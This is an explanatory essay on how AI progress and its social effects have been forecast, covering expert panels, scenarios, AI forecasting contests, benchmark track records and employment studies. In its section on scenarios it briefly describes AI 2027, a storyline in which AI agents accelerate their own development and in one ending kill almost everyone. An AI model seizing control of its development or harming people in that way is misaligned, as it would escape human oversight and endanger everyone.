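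A base rate is harder still to use for something that has never happened, because the rate is zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed estimating the chance that an event occurs next time as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of times it has occurred in n trials. For a kind of AI accident that nobody has yet seen, counting from 1956, when AI research got its name, gives 70 years without one and an estimate of 1/72, or 1.4%, for next year. Counting only the four years since ChatGPT's release gives 1/6, or 17%. The rule doesn't determine which period is relevant. Much of the dispute over whether AI will spread like electricity is likewise about which reference class to use.

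### Expert panels

When past cases are a poor guide, researchers often ask experts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, started in 2025 with 339 experts, including AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers and economists. LEAP puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record on short-run questions. It sends out a new round of questions every month and repeats some in later rounds.

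When the same people answer a question twice, a change in their average answer reflects changed opinions rather than a change in who responded. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. On the scale they used, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals changed their rating by no more than one point.

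A panel's results depend on who is on it. Epoch AI analysed a 2025 survey whose 421 participants were recruited mainly through a newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The group may still forecast benchmark scores well, but its views can't be assumed to match those of AI experts in general.

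Expert opinion also becomes outdated quickly. When LEAP's spring round opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task that any measured system completed with 80% success took a person 1.5 hours. METR had measured a system at just over three hours before the round closed three weeks later.

### Why combine many forecasts?

Panels usually report the median, which is the middle answer when the forecasts are listed from earliest to latest. Suppose five people expect a milestone in 2028, 2030, 2032, 2040 and 2200. The median is 2032, but the average is 2066, which is decades from any of the forecasts because the 2200 forecast raises it.

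The median is also at least as close to the truth as half of the forecasts. If the true value is above the median, every forecast at or below the median is at least as far off, and the reverse holds if the true value is below it. A reader who doesn't know which forecasters are good therefore does better, on the whole, using the median than picking a forecaster at random.

Combining forecasts helps less when forecasters make the same mistakes. Suppose each forecast is off by a shared error b plus an individual error with standard deviation σ. The shared error would be large if, for example, all the forecasters had read the same optimistic report. If the individual errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average of n forecasts is b² + σ²/n. With b = 5 and σ = 20, a single forecaster is typically off by about 21 and the average of 100 by about 5.4. Adding more forecasters cannot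 bring that below 5. For bell-shaped errors, the median behaves similarly, though the individual errors cancel slightly more slowly.

### The Delphi method

In an ordinary meeting, people may defer to whoever is most senior or speaks first. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid this. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. An organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and the experts may revise their answers. The process repeats for several rounds.

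In an early trial of the Delphi method, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US munitions production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the final ones from 167 to 360. This convergence doesn't show that the final answers were more accurate. People may move towards the group because they have learned something or because they dislike being the outlier, and the final figures don't show which. It therefore helps to report the first-round answers alongside the final ones. MIT researchers have since used the method to assess risks from AI.

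### Scenarios

A scenario describes how the future might go without necessarily giving a probability. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, has set out four paths for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. A government can check whether a plan, such as one for retraining workers, would work on each path. It cannot use the OECD's scenarios alone to decide how much to spend on each possibility, because that requires probabilities.

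*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a single detailed storyline. In it, a fictional company uses AI agents to speed up its own research until the agents become superintelligent. The story then splits into two endings, and in one of them AI kills almost everyone. The detail makes its assumptions easier to examine, because a reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the step where the story goes wrong.

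Adding detail to a story also makes it feel more likely, even though it makes the story less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion was only one of many ways for relations to break down. If a story has ten steps, each 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. Its ending may be more likely, since other events could also lead to it.

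### Conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasts assign probabilities to the branches of a scenario. Policymakers can use them to compare the consequences of different decisions, but readers often overlook the condition.

In LEAP's spring round, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. If that happened, the median expert saw an even chance of it happening by 2050. Someone who held both views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would reach 50% only some years later.

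A conditional forecast may also fail to show what a policy would cause. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious AI accident next year. A government has a 60% chance of passing a strict safety law if the accident happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Without the law, the chance of an accident the following year is 40% if the first accident happened and 10% if it didn't. The law cuts both figures by a quarter, to 30% and 7.5%.

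The law passes with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25, and in 72% of the cases where it passes, it follows an accident. The chance of a further accident if the law passes is 0.72 × 30% + 0.28 × 7.5%, or about 24%. If the law does not pass, the same calculation gives about 15%. Reporting these two figures, though both are correct, would make a helpful law look harmful.

The remedy is to make separate forecasts for the dangerous and the safer world. Alexander notes that ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. These forecasts are hard to test because nobody can rerun history. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

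### AI systems as forecasters

The institute also runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Its dataset questions are generated automatically from statistics such as share prices and economic indicators, and its market questions come from prediction websites, where people bet on events or forecast them for points.

In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The highest-ranked system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters what it finds. Several models then make forecasts, and another model weighs their reasoning to produce the final probability. On market questions, the system ranked above the median superforecaster, which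 no AI system had done before.

"Indistinguishable" means that the data are consistent with equal skill, but do not show that skill is equal. The institute also had to estimate how superforecasters would have done on the 2026 questions, because it had last collected their predictions in 2024. It planned a new round with them for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, raised other objections in *Not So Fast*. It points out that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data. It also suspects that AI systems copy the market. On an earlier version of the test, forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model was given.

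In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any forecaster on ForecastBench did better than copying the market price. Of the 527 tested by 11 August, none had clearly done so after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This weakens the case that AI has learned to out-forecast the crowd, but it also leaves little evidence that superforecasters can do so on these questions.

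The forecasting website Metaculus runs FutureEval, a contest in which humans and AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question in summer 2026, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Two equally good teams would show a gap at least as large as the latest one about 94% of the time (p = 0.935), so the difference was far from statistically significant. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual rankings.

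Combining forecasts also has limits, because adding weak forecasters who share the same faults makes a team worse. In Wilson's results, the team of ten bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08.

### From short questions to long ones

These contests use questions that resolve quickly. According to Metaculus, the spring season of FutureEval had 297 scored questions, all about events due by May 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives examples from another Metaculus contest, such as who would win Nepal's elections and whether the United States would attack Iran. Skill at answering such questions may not carry over to forecasting AI's effects on society in 2040.

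Fast results let forecasters find and correct their mistakes, whereas they won't get any feedback on a question about 2040 for 14 years. But short contests barely test whether someone has the right growth rate. Forecasts based on doubling times of four and seven months differ by only about 8% after one month, though they end up far apart after several years.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many superforecasters think AI does well on questions with plenty of data and struggles where data are sparse and context matters. Most questions about the long-run effects of AI have sparse data and depend on context, and few have a market price for an AI system to copy. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander reports that experts he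 spoke to expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still behind top superforecasters. Neither humans nor AI systems have had much chance to be scored on long-run questions, so these findings don't show that human forecasters are reliable on them.

### The survey question that people misread

Even a well-designed survey can mislead if readers, or its own authors, misinterpret its questions. LEAP's first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most closely match a scenario of rapid AI progress. But the experts had estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the best match.

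Two people can give the same answer to that question but have very different forecasts. Someone could answer 23% because they are certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid", which leaves no chance of a majority choosing it, or because they see a 23% chance that every panellist will choose it.

A careful respondent's answer will also usually differ from their own probability. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. She therefore expects an average share of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15%, or 30%. The institute scored squared errors, so 30% is her best answer. If it had scored absolute errors, her best answer would have been 15%. Few people are likely to have worked this out in the middle of a long survey, and some probably just gave their own probability of rapid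 progress.

The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the mismatch. It had chosen the odd wording because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. The question was one of 18, and the institute argued that the report's main findings had other support. Still, the correction cannot recover what each expert had in mind. In the spring 2026 round, the institute's question about AGI asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree. That is much easier to interpret, though it still mixes a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel.

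## How accurate have forecasts of AI capability been?

Most scored forecasts of AI capability since 2022 predicted slower progress than occurred. Company leaders, by contrast, have usually given dates that were too early. Both enthusiasts and sceptics have been too sure of their numbers. Every track record also depends partly on which questions someone chose to ask.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament on threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months, with incentives to give reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The forecasts became final on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

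The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. On four questions about AI's results in tests and competitions, both groups of forecasters gave the actual outcome less than a 50% chance.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
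| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' olympiad forecast has a Brier score of (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts' has a score of (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. The worst possible score is 1, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The two Brier scores are close even though the experts gave the event almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The logarithmic scores are further apart, at 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts.

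Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so one miss proves little. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, though they shouldn't count as independent errors because the same advances in language models lay behind all four. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems got a perfect score at the olympiad a year after the gold medal.

Although the experts did better on AI, the two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.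 In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI scores may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology, as well as knowledge of AI.

Individual forecasters in both groups were also less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend. *Long range subjective probability* describes a similar result from the late 20th century, when political experts had trouble beating base rates on leadership changes, policy and the economy.

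The institute points out that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicted no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. The result is a good reason to start from the trend, but it does not show that human forecasters add nothing.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers' forecasts have an uneven record. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 of them when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. Alexander checked the answers several years later in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Six of the median dates were too early and six were too late. The researchers were badly wrong only about the video game Angry Birds, where they had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players by then, and it had not.

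Grace put the same questions to a mostly new group in the summer of 2022. This time nine milestones arrived before the median date and none after it. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, an AI system beat champion poker players in 2019, but the 2022 group expected this in 2027. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT passed five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

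Alexander suspects that many respondents named a delay that sounded about right for a hard problem, whatever the year. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone's expected date moved three years later. An answer of "about six years from now" that would have proved accurate in 2016 would have been badly wrong if repeated in 2022. The wording of a question also changed the answers far more than it would have if respondents had held settled views. In 2016 the median date for machines outperforming workers at every task was 2061, but when Grace asked about every occupation, it was 2138.

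The 2016 group's forecasts look worse now than when Alexander graded them. The group's median forecast for when AI would prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066, and the 2022 group's was 2037. In May 2026, AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one mathematician writes that they would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

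The largest miss was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Problem, was about 2054. OpenAI's solution came in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

The researchers' median forecast of 2054 still allowed some chance of success in 2026, so this outcome alone does not show that they were miscalibrated. But other groups also expected slower progress than occurred. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd himself put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people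 who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Forecasters who followed AI closely did better over a single year. AI Digest surveyed 421 people, and Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the best results at the end of 2025. Some participants also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value, so about 80% of these ranges should contain it if the group was calibrated.

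| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70% |

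The median forecasts were close for RE-Bench and FrontierMath but 20 points too low for Cybench. Epoch AI concludes from the forecasters' reasons that some had not extended the existing trend on Cybench. Others had expected AI companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because those scores would attract scrutiny.

The FrontierMath median was less impressive than it looks, because it combined two groups of forecasters whose errors partly cancelled. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) explains that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3's score of 24% already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards overreacted, and their median was roughly 10 points too high.

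Participants did worse at forecasting OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. They gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The participants' average Brier score was about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge their skill. Epoch AI thinks the main error on weapons was underestimating how much models could help people without expertise.

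People who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected this later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Forecasts for 2026

By 2026 even some of the more optimistic forecasts were too low. When Todd joined the LEAP expert panel in August 2025, he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The best score reached 94% by September 2026. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts saw an even chance that models would solve 55% of the benchmark's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Models have exceeded both figures even on the hardest problems, where *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) puts the best score at about 90%.

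Forecasts also underestimated progress in programming. Todd expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, to reach 23% by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average for experts, superforecasters or the public, but the best system had scored 53% a year before the deadline. In LEAP's spring round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict the longest METR time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Before the round closed, one system had passed the public's figure and nearly reached the other two. Todd had predicted 6 hours, which still seemed on track in October.

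Revenue also grew faster than many forecasters expected, though it depends on adoption as well as capability. Participants in the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may be too high.

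Todd chose which forecasts to review, and his headline suits his argument in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. But LEAP had fixed the questions and recorded the answers in advance, so he could not have adjusted those forecasts to support his view.

### How close has *AI 2027* come?

*AI 2027* contains dated, numerical predictions, which its authors have graded twice. They compare how quickly each quantity has changed in reality with how quickly it changed in the scenario. A pace of 75% means that a change that took nine months in the scenario took twelve in reality.

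*Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, from early 2026, estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. That figure weighted each category of prediction equally. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, which the authors considered less informative. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, but the authors had removed some older predictions, so the increase does not necessarily mean that progress sped up.

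Some individual predictions were too high and others too low. According to Todd, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. AI had sped up research less than the authors predicted, and they now think this is partly because it was helping less at the start of the scenario than they had assumed. They had also expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals at the end of 2025, but now estimate its lead was no more than two months. In the scenario, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which it had not done in reality.

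Even at 70%, the scenario was more accurate than most of the forecasts Todd reviewed. However, its authors graded themselves, and its most dramatic events are set in 2027. Accurate predictions about benchmarks and revenue are weak evidence that AI will soon take over its own development. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), three of the authors postponed their median dates for a superhuman programmer during 2025, and two of them then moved theirs earlier in the first quarter of 2026.

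### Predictions that came late

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. According to Fortune (2025), he added that AI might be writing nearly all code within a year.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the first prediction seven months later. It charitably took Amodei to mean only Anthropic's code and concluded that the prediction was probably still false. Anthropic reported reaching 90% for September 2026 in a stock market filing, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Even if Amodei meant only Anthropic's code, his prediction was 12 to 15 months too early.

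AI's share of all the world's code is harder to establish. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the prediction after a year and concluded that AI might well be generating 90% of new lines, though its writer had expected the prediction to look ridiculous. An online discussion of the forecast, *Dario Amodei*, objects that counting lines is meaningless because a trivial script can produce any number of them. The share of code is certainly a poor guide to productivity. If AI did 90% of programmers' work instantly, they would get ten times as much done, but one author's estimate in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* is that AI makes programmers at the leading AI companies only about twice as fast.

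Other prominent predictions failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted only one as true, that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site is small and by design collects the loudest claims, so its 20% success rate does not apply to forecasts in general.

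Its grading can also mix up capability and impact. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The site counts this prediction as a failure because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase is good evidence against Hinton's career advice but weak evidence about how well software could read scans in 2021.

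Forecasters were predicting AI milestones too early as far back as the 1950s. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has graded 69 of its own yearly predictions and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. It attributes its misses more to timing than to direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this happened later.

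When company leaders say something will happen in six months, Todd suggests expecting it in six to 18. Amodei's prediction roughly fits this rule. But the rule describes a period of unusually fast progress and would not have helped with Simon and Newell's predictions.

### Ranges that are too narrow

A forecaster can be overconfident whether their central estimate is too high or too low. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, published in November 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini posed questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For most quantities, he asked readers for a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

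Carlini (2025) could tell that people's 90% confidence ranges were too narrow before any of the answers were known. When asked how the best AI system would rank in a programming contest, people gave ranges so narrow and so different that no possible result would fall inside more than half of them. If people were well calibrated, about 90% of the ranges would contain the result. Some were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Others thought that AI could not beat half the contestants in a programming contest, which Carlini believed it could probably do already.

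He found the same overconfidence throughout the survey, among people who expected AI to put everyone out of work and among those who dismissed it as a fad. His readers chose to take part, so they may not represent forecasters in general. The participants in the AI Digest survey gave much better ranges for benchmarks, perhaps because they had recent scores to work from and only a year to forecast. But only 58% of their 80% ranges for revenue contained the actual figure.

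### Why were so many forecasts too slow?

Todd traces his errors to mistakes that other forecasters probably shared. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. A quantity like the time horizon grows sixfold in 18 months if it doubles every seven months, and 23-fold if it doubles every four. The geometric midpoint is about 12-fold, or half of what the faster trend produces. Hedging was reasonable when the evidence was unclear, and his forecasts would have been too high if the old trend had returned. Todd thinks he also gave too little weight to further acceleration.

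He had also read benchmark scores on a linear scale. If a score rises from 2% to 4%, a linear reading suggests that a similar improvement would take a system from 10% to 12%. On a log-odds scale, it would take the system from 10% to nearly 20%. This mistake matters most when scores are low, which is when people tend to start forecasting progress on a new benchmark.

Todd's third mistake was to expect a larger gap between solving test problems with known answers and discovering something new. *Calabi-Yau at 50* provides a way to measure that gap. FrontierMath also includes 49 problems that no mathematician had solved, and by autumn 2026 AI systems had solved ten of them, five alone and five with human help. That is a success rate of 20%, compared with about 90% on the hardest test problems, so the gap is real. But it did not prevent AI systems from solving one problem that the benchmark's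 organisers had classed as a major advance and another that they had classed as a breakthrough.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counts 717 open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, far more than the fixed list of 49, and lists only 103 as still open and 93 as partly solved. But mathematicians rarely write papers about problems AI made no progress on, so this success rate is probably inflated and the fixed list is the better test.

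One wrong input can also make a forecast fail. According to Alexander's review, quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, an older forecast by Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become, but it assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, and 200% multiplies it by 243. Cotra had relied mostly on a study of one comparatively easy image-recognition task, where most of the possible improvements had already happened.

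### How the choice of questions affects the score

Researchers tend to build benchmarks for abilities that AI is just beginning to show, because a test does not help them compare systems that all score 0% or all score 100%. Benchmark forecasts therefore cover the abilities most likely to improve soon.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 abilities will improve sharply over the next two years. Researchers build tests for 15 of those 20 and for 15 of the other 80. A forecaster who gives every ability a 20% chance of improving sharply is calibrated across all 100. But 15 of the 30 tested abilities improve sharply, so anyone who scores only those will conclude that the forecaster badly underestimated AI. The forecaster could have avoided this by treating the existence of a test as evidence that an ability will improve sharply, and giving each tested ability a 50% chance.

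Other ways of choosing questions distort the results differently. A collection of bold claims by famous people will make forecasters look too optimistic, because journalists seldom report predictions that little will change. Questions about physical skills can have the same effect. In 2016, researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, one of the dates that proved too early. The State of AI Report deliberately predicts unlikely events, because predicting that nothing unusual will happen would score well but tell readers little.

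The mix of questions also makes it hard to say whether AI is unusually difficult to forecast. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts outscored a simple base-rate formula by 0.88 on the AI questions and by 1.25 on the full set. AI may be harder to predict, or Metaculus may ask harder questions about it.

Choosing the questions before anyone knows the answers prevents a reviewer from picking only the most striking errors. The 2022 tournament did this, and its next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

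## How accurate have forecasts of AI's effects on society been?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI's capabilities would improve and overestimated how soon AI would have large effects on society. The evidence about societal effects is weaker, because few people who predicted mass unemployment or stolen elections gave a number and a date, and several of the forecasts that do have dates are not due until the 2030s.

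### The 47% estimate

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation. Together with machine learning researchers, they judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on these judgements, using nine features of each job, such as how much originality, negotiation or manual dexterity it required. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, and Frey and Osborne counted anything above 70% as high risk.

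Many people read this as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. US employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and more than 155 million in 2024, while unemployment fell from 7.4% to 4.0%. The model gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of being automatable, and their number grew from about 1.3 million to about 1.6 million.

Frey and Osborne estimated which occupations computers would be technically able to take over in "perhaps a decade or two", not how many jobs would vanish. They did not model wages, regulation or demand. Their figure was also higher because they treated each occupation as a unit. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) looked at the tasks that individual workers reported doing and estimated that 9% of US jobs were at high risk. A bookkeeper who also deals with clients, for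 example, is harder to replace than one who only enters figures.

The 2013 estimate has a mixed record even as a forecast of capability. It gave restaurant cooks a 96% probability and waiters 94%, but software developers and writers only about 4%. AI now writes prose and code well, while people still cook and serve most restaurant meals. Frey and Osborne also thought low-paid jobs were most at risk, but *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) finds that the jobs most exposed to current AI tend to be better paid.

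### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton also treated a job as a single task when he advised in 2016 that people stop training radiologists. He told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Deena Mousa, 2025) cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching.

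Faster work can also increase demand. Suppose software lets each radiologist read 25% more scans, and doctors respond to the shorter waits by ordering 40% more. Hospitals then need 12% more radiologists (1.4/1.25 = 1.12). If doctors order only 10% more scans, hospitals need 12% fewer radiologists.

### Young workers in the United States

In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). That forecast runs to 2030, but if he is right, some signs should appear earlier. Researchers have looked for them among young office workers, because chatbots can already do many of the tasks companies give beginners.

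Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, use records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. The researchers rank occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could do or speed up their tasks, and divide them into fifths.

Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there is no sign of mass displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed fifths is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three.

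Almost half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and the age group's total employment fell by only 1.9%, so the gap does not mean that AI has eliminated a fifth of these jobs. The gap is still growing, though, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Firms were hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more. As one would expect if AI were a cause, young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly used Claude to do tasks for them, but showed no such pattern where people mostly used it to help with their own work.

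Critics have proposed other causes. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and the result hardly changed. In their main sample, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth.

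Education makes much more difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of workers with degrees, as well as for interest rates and remote work, the relative fall shrinks to 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3. The data are therefore consistent with both no effect and the full original effect. The adjustment may remove the influence of other causes, such as weak demand for graduates in general, but it may also remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. For these reasons, they present their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

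### Why do studies of jobs disagree?

SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the French central bank published in October 2026, finds the same pattern in France, where permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports a shortfall of 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. However, fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

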